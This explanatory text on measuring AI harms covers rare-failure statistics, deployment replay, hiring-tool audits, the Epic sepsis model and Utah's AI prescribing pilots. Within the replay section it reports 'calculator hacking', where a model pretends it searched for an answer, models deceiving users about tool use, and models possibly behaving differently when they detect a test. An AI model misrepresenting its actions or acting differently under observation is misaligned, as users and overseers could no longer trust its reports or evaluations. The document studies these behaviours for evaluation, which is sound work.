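Most trials are too short to capture how people change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of assisted decisions and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They separate four effects, which a hypothetical clinic can illustrate. Its clinicians make errors in 20% of cases if they have never used the tool, 14% when they first use it, 17% after months of use, and 23% if the clinic then takes it away.

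- The *immediate effect* is the change on first use, from 20% to 14%, or 6 points fewer errors.
- The *habituation effect* is the change from first use to long use, from 14% to 17%, or 3 points more.
- The *global effect* compares long use with never having the tool. It is the sum of the other two, or 3 points fewer errors.
- The *skilling effect* compares clinicians who have lost the tool with those who never had it, 23% against 20%. The extra 3 points are a loss of skill.

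A one-week trial would measure only the 6-point benefit. To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people use the tool throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Switching the tool on and off at random for each patient does not work well, because what a clinician learns from assisted cases carries over to unassisted ones.

Skills can also improve. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. The clinicians with the tool may have become better clinicians, or only better at writing notes that didn't trigger alerts. Penda would have to take the tool away to find out which. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluations should routinely test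 what people can do unaided after using a model.

Detecting rare harms requires far more people than most trials enrol. Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious adverse events to AI Consult among the 4,693 assisted patients. If there are no cases among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence, which here is about one patient in 1,560. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so the result is consistent with anything from no serious harms to about 250 a year. The researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

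The model may also be out of date by the time a trial is published. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), published their results on 26 June 2026. By then OpenAI had released several successors to GPT-4o. A newer model probably makes fewer mistakes, but clinicians may also check it less, so we cannot predict from the trial how often they would catch the remaining mistakes.

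## Why tests before release miss harms that appear later

A model can pass every test before release and still harm people afterwards. Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. Others appear only in uses that nobody tested, or after the model or the world around it has changed. Harm can also build up across many deployers that share a model, even if each deployer's results look acceptable.

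### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a provider asks its assistant 10,000 questions about medicines and finds no dangerous answers. If each answer has the same probability p of being dangerous, the chance that all n answers in a test are safe is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean test, a statistician looks for the p that would produce one only 5% of the time:

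(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. This is the *rule of three*, which also gave the upper limit on serious harms in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. If a test of 10,000 answers finds no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 dangerous answers in 100 million conversations.

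That figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But a test of this size will usually miss a failure that is somewhat rarer than that. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, a test of 10,000 questions has a 90% chance of finding none, while 100 million conversations will contain about 1,000 dangerous answers.

The provider would need 3 million safe answers to lower the limit to one in a million, and something would have to check them all. An automated grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms.

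Comparing two groups also takes many cases, even when errors are common. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about this many cases in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. For error rates of 5% and 4%, the formula gives about 6,700 cases per group. If one group makes up only 5% of users, a random sample would need about 135,000 conversations to include that many from the group. The tester can reduce this total by deliberately sampling more of the smaller group, but halving the gap to half a percentage point raises the requirement to about 28,000 cases per group.

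### Forecasting rare failures

An ordinary test gets one answer to each query and records whether it is bad. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, called its *elicitation probability*. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries, the request's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, and an ordinary test will almost certainly count it as safe.

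The researchers take the ten highest probabilities in a test and extrapolate from them to a larger number of queries. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood will be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from fitting a line to the ten highest values. Under this formula, −ln Q shrinks by the same proportion every time the number of queries grows tenfold.

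For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

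To check such forecasts, the researchers used a language model to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the results. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they may lead a provider to release an unsafe model.

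An error of up to a factor of ten is acceptable for deciding whether a failure needs more investigation, but not for estimating how many people it will harm. The comparison went up to only 90,000 requests, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives. The larger set of requests came from the same source as the smaller one, so the experiment did not test what happens when users ask for something new. The researchers also did not test the method on factual errors, such as a wrong dose.

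Small risks can add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 86%.

Newer methods try to measure very small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, for which plain sampling takes too much computation. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million failure, for example, might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use more of the computation on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, then correct the estimate to account for this. Both methods reduce the computation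 needed to measure a failure that the tester has already defined, but they don't reveal failures that nobody has thought of.

### Uses that the provider did not test

A larger sample helps only if it resembles real use. The provider of a general-purpose model does not know every task that deployers will give it, the instructions they will write, the data they will connect or the languages their users speak. A hospital might connect an assistant to its own list of medicines, while a benefits office might connect one to a website with outdated pages. In hiring audits, adding a company's details to the prompt produced racial gaps that had not appeared with a simpler prompt.

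*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores fall when test questions are made more like real conversations. It took standard questions about health, mathematics and safety and added complications that should not change the right answer. In some versions, the user mentioned their first language or insurance, or wrote in an apologetic or assertive style. In others, the user stated a mistaken belief, added a loosely related fact, or asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered.

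The researchers gave both versions to nine models and counted how many right answers became wrong. On the health questions, loosely related context had the largest effect, turning 27.2% of right answers wrong. Cues about the user's first language or style turned more than 17% wrong in some cases.

These rates probably overstate the effect of the complications. The models' settings allowed some randomness, so some answers would have changed even if the researchers had repeated the original question, and the rates include those changes. The health results come from only 100 questions. An automated check confirmed that only 35% of the altered safety questions were still requests for the same thing, partly because the checking model refused to handle some of them. The study is therefore better evidence that scores on tidy questions can overstate performance in use than it is of how large the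 gap will be.

Only a deployer can run some of the missing tests. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between providers and deployers. The table applies this division to the résumé screener and the question-answering assistant.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | How it trained the model and what it changed between versions | Who its users or applicants are, and which instructions and data it added |
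| What it can test before release | Errors and biases that persist across many prompts, and whether safeguards survive further training | Its own prompt, job descriptions and cut-off, using past applications or questions |
| What it cannot test | Uses that it does not know about | The effects of training choices that it cannot see |

Raman and colleagues oppose setting a fixed standard of fairness for a general-purpose model, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.80, because the right standard depends on the decision. Even training a model never to produce racist language, which seems harmless, may make it useless to someone searching old property deeds for clauses that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

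They would instead require providers and deployers to share information. Providers would disclose which deployers use their model and in what fields, so that investigators could trace a harm to its source. Deployers would disclose how they use the model and which groups their users belong to. Some of this could go only to auditors or regulators, because public disclosure might expose users to surveillance.

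Deployers may not notice which of their choices matter. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) studied whether AI agents in small firms stayed within their instructions. How a firm configured the model mattered far more than which model it chose. A provider's tests usually specify a task precisely, whereas a small firm may describe a job to the agent in a single sentence, so good test results are a poor guide to how well the agent will do that job.

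A deployer can test its system with simulated customers before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that tested customer-service agents this way and could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The tests revealed failed calls to software tools and a faulty server configuration. To avoid changing real accounts, the company replaced any tool that could do so with an imitation that returned made-up data, so the tests could not show whether the real tools would respond slowly or make unintended changes.

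### Replaying real conversations

A provider that already has a model in use can test the next one on what people actually ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI took conversations with one model, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the next model write the reply. They used automated graders to count cases of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the replies, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, they ran the same graders on its real conversations and compared the results with the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

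When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For some behaviours, OpenAI also had a conventional test made of difficult prompts. For those behaviours, replay was right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Replay was less impressive at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was helped by the fact that many rates did stay about the same, but a provider that relied on it would get no warning of a change.

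The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the software used for the replay and the real product. For tasks with many tool calls, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, its imitations became almost impossible to tell from real responses.

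The conversations excluded business accounts, file attachments and traffic from other companies' software, so the results do not cover an employer's résumé screener built on an OpenAI model. A replay of 1 million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's records, but they can replay public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

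Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In this study, a detector model correctly labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

### Changes after release

A test evaluates one version of a model under current conditions, and both can change. If a government shortens the deadline for benefits appeals from 60 days to 30, an assistant that gave the right date in testing will give the wrong one until somebody updates its sources. Job applicants may begin to write their résumés with AI, so a screening model can no longer use polished prose to identify the careful ones. Test results can also stop being reliable when a system is moved to a new setting, as hospitals found with Epic's model for predicting sepsis.

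Ordinary changes in what people ask may affect how often a model behaves badly as much as replacing the model does. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical bad behaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time, so not all of the variation came from users. The researchers concluded that replaying past conversations would probably give more accurate results if only the most recent ones were used.

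Providers also update the models themselves, sometimes without changing the interface the deployer sees. An update can change an employer's impact ratio even if it shifts every applicant's score by the same amount. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the employer's cut-off admits 50% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.80. The update then lowers every score by half a standard deviation. If the employer keeps the same cut-off, 31% of group A and 23% of group B pass, and the ratio falls to 0.73.

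An employer can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of past applications and running them through every new version before relying on it. If the provider allows it, the employer can also keep using the old version until the tests are complete. That only postpones the change, because providers eventually retire old models. A fixed set also becomes less representative as applicants change, so the employer needs to add recent applications.

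### Predictions that change the data

Using a model can also change the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of effect *performative prediction* in 2020. Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur, is a simple example.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of street crime, but past records place 60% of it in the north. Police follow a forecast based on those records and send six patrols to the north and four to the south. If each patrol records five offences a month wherever it works, the new records will show 30 offences in the north and 20 in the south. The north's share is again 60%, so the forecast looks accurate, and northern residents continue to face more police stops. If the police instead send all ten patrols to the north because its forecast is higher, the next records will show no crime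 in the south.

More data will not correct the error, because the patrols determine what gets recorded. The police could compare the forecasts with victim surveys, which do not depend on where officers patrol, or assign some patrols at random.

If a résumé screener rejects everyone with a career break, the employer's later records will contain no recent hires who had a break and did well. A model retrained on those records will have no evidence that the rule was wrong. Applicants may also learn that the screener rewards certain phrases. As more of them use those phrases, the phrases become a weaker sign of who can do the job.

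A test on old records cannot measure the effects of a model's release, because the model had not yet influenced those records. A provider can simulate these effects before release, but the results will depend on its assumptions about how people will react. After release, interviewing a few rejected applicants chosen at random would supply some of the missing data.

### One model at many employers

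Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one in 9,500 people who apply to all ten will be rejected every time. If the employers all use the same model with the same job description and cut-off, they will all reject the same 40%. Each employer's selection rate is 60% in both cases, so testing at any single employer cannot reveal the difference. Researchers call this concentration of results on the same people *outcome homogenization*.

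*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not. The records cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, a model did not recommend 41.8% of the applicants for its position. The researchers counted these applicants as rejected because employers seldom considered them further.

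Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. A more careful comparison, using each position's actual rejection rate, also showed more complete rejections than chance would produce.

Some of the excess of complete rejections may have a legitimate cause, since independent recruiters would also tend to agree about a person poorly suited to every job. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the earlier experiment with about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies, in which complete rejections were about as common as chance predicts. But that experiment's designers had made the applications about equally appealing, so the companies had no clearly weak candidates to agree on.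 The comparison therefore does not show how much of the excess came from sharing a vendor.

A further analysis suggests that few people were unsuitable for every job. The researchers used 495 pymetrics models to score 939 applicants, including for jobs they hadn't applied for, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. When the researchers simulated people applying only to jobs related to their actual choices, each person had to apply to 25 jobs before the share rejected from all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

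A provider's overall results can also hide harm at individual employers. In these records, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants across all positions, an impact ratio of 0.90. The company's own research had likewise found no disparity large enough to cause concern. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% had a significant disparity against Black applicants with a ratio below 0.80, even after correcting for the number of positions tested. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers may have missed other disparities, because only 40% of applicants had stated their race and positions with too few of these applicants were left out.

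Employers may reject the same people even if they buy different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. However, all the firms used the same job description, and the simulation did not account for which applicants were suited to the job.

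Sharing a model can also hurt employers. As *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recounts, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that firms with a common algorithm may hire weaker applicants than if each used its own, less accurate method. With separate methods, one firm can hire a good applicant whom another has overlooked. In another theoretical model that the paper describes, a common algorithm can leave applicants better off on average, but this does not help those whom every firm rejects.

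### The dispute over testing models

Testing a model by itself may seem misguided if so much depends on how people use it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be ordinary, with the harmful content on a web page that the model never sees. To avoid ever writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend placing most defences outside the model, such as filters that scan incoming mail.

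This argument is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it applies less strongly to bias, and that studying models makes sense when people rely on them for legal or medical advice and get wrong answers. They still see some use in testing models. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

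If a model's biases persist after deployers adapt it, the provider can find and correct a discriminatory defect once instead of leaving every deployer to discover it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, compared language models' biases before and after adding prompts that adapted the models to a task, and found that the two were moderately to strongly correlated. For gender, the correlation was at least 0.94 on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. None of the prompts meant to reduce bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

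That is good evidence for testing the underlying model, but a bias that persists on one kind of task may not predict behaviour on another. Lum and colleagues found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and bias in longer writing tasks. Raman and colleagues think providers should not have much direct responsibility for later discrimination, because too little is known about how training choices affect it. They want providers to study the question and publish what they learn.

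Sample size is the strongest reason for providers to test. Suppose 1,000 deployers each run 300 tests and find no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, each can rule out only failure rates above 1%. A provider that ran all 300,000 tests could rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. The larger sample helps with failures that occur in much the same way for every deployer, such as a wrong answer about a common drug, but not with an error that comes from one hospital's outdated list of medicines.

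Unknown uses and feedback support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they depend on facts that the provider lacks or that do not yet exist. But the provider makes model updates itself, and Williams and colleagues showed that it can forecast some of their effects. Shared use supports both sides, because no test of a single model's answers will show that the same person has been rejected everywhere, but if the cause is a defect in the shared model, the provider can remove it for all the employers at once.

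Who runs the tests matters as well as where. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that safeguards in the model are necessary but not sufficient, because developers choose which risks to test for, set the acceptable level and then judge whether they have met it. Testing by deployers does not remove this conflict of interest, since an employer may also prefer not to find a disparity in its own hiring. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters: A Framework for Evaluating Safety Risks in Real-World LLM Applications*, warn that encouraging companies to test their own applications may shift the burden away from the model's developer, and say that these tests should add to the developer's tests instead of replacing them.

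Tests before release are most useful for finding common failures and defects that do not depend on the setting. With 1,000 representative questions, a provider can measure an error rate of 4% to within about 1.2 percentage points. Paired tests can detect a model that consistently favours one group's names. Replaying conversations can catch new problems as well as known ones. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. A deployer's trial run can catch a broken database connection before customers use the system.

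## Finding harms after release: audits, monitoring and incident reports

Once a system is in use, people can look for harm in its real decisions and answers. They have five main ways to do this.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled logs: reviewers check some of the real outputs | Common errors, and changes from month to month | What the user did next, and failures too rare for the sample |
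| Outside audits | Problems that the provider or deployer overlooked or preferred not to find | Anything absent from the data the auditor receives, and later changes |
| Complaints | Harms that nobody thought to test for | Harms to people who don't know that a model was involved |
| Incident databases | New kinds of failure, and patterns across companies | How often each failure happens |
| Staged release: close checks on the first users, lighter checks later | Frequent errors, while few people are exposed | Rare or slow harms, and harms to groups with few early users |

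### Sampling the logs

A provider whose assistant handles a million conversations a month cannot have people read them all. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate but contains few errors to learn from. The provider can instead run an automated grader over every conversation and have people check some of both the conversations it flags and the ones it passes.

Suppose the grader flags 20,000 of the million conversations. Reviewers read 500 of these and find 100 wrong answers, or 20%. They also read 500 of the other 980,000 and find five, or 1%. Scaling up both results gives the total number of wrong answers:

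20,000 × 20% + 980,000 × 1% = 4,000 + 9,800 = 13,800

The overall error rate is about 1.4%. More than two-thirds of the errors are in conversations that the grader passed, so a team that read only flagged conversations would miss them. The total is also uncertain, because five errors in a sample of 500 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The conversations that the grader passed could therefore contain between 3,000 and 23,000 wrong answers.

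A log of conversations doesn't show whether a user who received a false deadline then missed the real one. To find out, the provider would have to contact some users later, as Penda Health did when it telephoned patients. An employer's log records the harm more directly, because a rejection is itself the loss of a chance at a job. If applicants have stated their race and sex, the employer can recalculate its impact ratios every month.

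Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of signalling a disparity that does not exist, a year of independent tests has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The employer can set a stricter threshold for monthly tests or check whether the disparity persists in the next month's data.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Incident databases such as the one Hoffmann studied show that a failure can happen and sometimes how it happened. To learn how often it happens, an analyst also needs to know how much people use the system and what share of the harms anyone reports:

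harms per use = reports ÷ (share of harms reported × number of uses)

The table applies this to two hypothetical assistants.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Share of harms reported | 2% | 0.5% |
| Actual harms | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Conversations | 100 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 200 |

Assistant A has four times as many reports, but a conversation with assistant B is ten times as likely to cause harm. Trends can mislead in the same way. Reports about a product may double because twice as many people use it, or because a news story prompted earlier victims to come forward.

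Providers usually know how many conversations their products handle, but seldom what share of harms people report. They could estimate that share by looking for harms in a random sample of their logs and checking how many had led to a complaint. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department made a similar comparison for hospitals, checking harms that reviewers had found in Medicare patients' records against the hospitals' own incident reports. Hospital staff had reported only about 14% of those harms. For a résumé screener, the share reported is probably very low, because rejected applicants rarely see their scores.

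### The Epic sepsis model

Outside researchers can measure errors directly if they have a model's outputs and the real outcomes. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, built a model to warn clinicians that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an *external validation* (a test on new patients by people other than the developer) of the model. They ran the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019.

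Epic had reported a ranking accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. They also examined the alerts at a threshold within the range that Epic recommended:

- Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 843 of these (33%) and missed the other 1,709.
- It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis.
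- It identified 183 patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not given antibiotics promptly. These are the patients whom an alert was most likely to help, and they made up 7% of all those with sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital. Patrick Lyons and colleagues later reported, in 2023, that performance did vary between hospitals, with ranking accuracy between 0.55 and 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will perform at another.

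Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024 another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, suggested that the original version's reported accuracy may have been high because the model was picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. The model's ranking accuracy was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was close to chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The patients were in hospital between 2018 and 2020, so the study does not show how well the revised model works.

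Hospitals can sometimes spot a problem before they know patients' outcomes. When Covid-19 reached the United States in 2020, the number of patients in 24 hospitals fell by 35% while the model's daily alerts rose by 43%, according to another study by Wong's group, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The Michigan hospital switched the alerts off that April. The number of alerts is easy to track, and a sudden change is a reason to check the model, though it doesn't show that the alerts are wrong.

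The Michigan researchers could count missed cases because the hospital's records showed who had developed sepsis, whether or not the model raised an alert. An employer has no record of how rejected applicants would have performed.

### New York City's audit law

New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software when Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

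If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor reports impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

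Using the median score as the cut-off can make a tool look fairer than it is in practice, because the ratio tends to fall as the cut-off gets stricter. An employer that interviews only the top few applicants could therefore publish a ratio of about 0.80 for a tool whose ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is much lower.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

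The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this definition, so two firms with the same software can have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it *null compliance* when an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit has broken the law.

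The published results are also unlikely to be typical. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.80, but in a companion study, people at auditing firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Posting a bad ratio can give applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and a lawyer may consider the fine for not posting the smaller risk.

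This kind of selection can make published audits unrepresentative. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.80. If 20 employers with ratios of 0.80 or more post their results and only one with a lower ratio does, about 95% of the published audits will show a ratio of 0.80 or more.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Some employers and auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so readers could not see whether the ratios had changed.

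Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data on race and sex could often hide a ratio below 0.80. Suppose an audit reports that 250 of 500 applicants from group A advanced and 225 of 500 from group B, a ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not state their group, and 40 of them advanced. If all 200 belonged to group B, its rate would be 265 out of 700, and the ratio would fall to 0.76. They would probably come from both groups, but readers can't tell from the published ratio how much the missing data could change it.

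The law allows an employer to use an audit that pools data from several employers if it contributed some of the data. The pooled ratio can be good even when the ratio at one employer is poor, much as the overall figures in the pymetrics records did not show disparities in individual positions.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit, but applicants first have to know that the employer used a tool. Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises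 Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review could not find employers that should have published one but had not.

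The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints. Those are the changes most likely to reveal employers that use a tool without disclosing it.

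### Utah's AI prescriptions

A staged release limits the number of people exposed to a new system while its provider learns how well it works. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients give basic health information and upload photos of their face. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments, and anything else goes to a clinician.

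*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. From the 101st to the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after prescriptions are issued. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

Suppose the physicians find no errors. By the rule of three, the first stage would show with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients the limit would be about 0.6%, or 60 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000. (Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage would cover about the next 500 patients. That would make 600 in all and a limit of 0.5%.)

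These limits apply only to errors that the reviewers would notice. If they catch half of the wrong prescriptions, finding no errors in 500 patients rules out only rates above 1.2%. They may catch fewer if they come to trust the AI, especially when they review a prescription that it has already issued. They also rely on much the same information as the AI, so if a patient does not mention a pregnancy or an allergy, the reviewers may miss the error too.

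A low overall limit can hide a high error rate in a small group. For example, the AI might read photographs of dark skin less accurately. If 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin, finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 6%. The review would also probably miss a rare but serious reaction. If one patient in 5,000 has such a reaction, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 500 will.

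Other harms take time to appear. A treatment that looked reasonable when the AI chose it may prove too weak and leave the patient with permanent scars. Nolla's weekly check-ins may catch some of these cases, because patients who are not improving are passed to a clinician. Harm to patients who cancel their subscription may go unnoticed.

The third stage has to detect problems that arise later, for example after a model update. Suppose that at this stage Nolla treats 1,000 new patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update causes wrong prescriptions for 1% of patients. Each week's sample has an 18% chance of including at least one patient with a wrong prescription. Finding the first error would take five or six weeks on average, by which time about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

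Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Such tests can show whether the AI interprets photographs correctly, but not whether patients describe their health accurately or use the treatment as directed.

Nolla must send the state monthly reports that include the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed, so officials can calculate a rate, but the public may not be able to. Utah has an earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In its update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety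 incident, but it did not say how many patients had used the service. Assuming somebody reported every incident, no incidents among 50 patients would rule out rates above about 6%, while none among 5,000 would rule out rates above 0.06%.

In that period a clinician still had to authorise every renewal, so the record shows how the AI and the clinician performed together. According to the update, the two disagreed in some cases, and Doctronic rated none of these above "minor-to-moderate risk". These disagreements are better evidence of how the AI would perform alone than the absence of incidents is.

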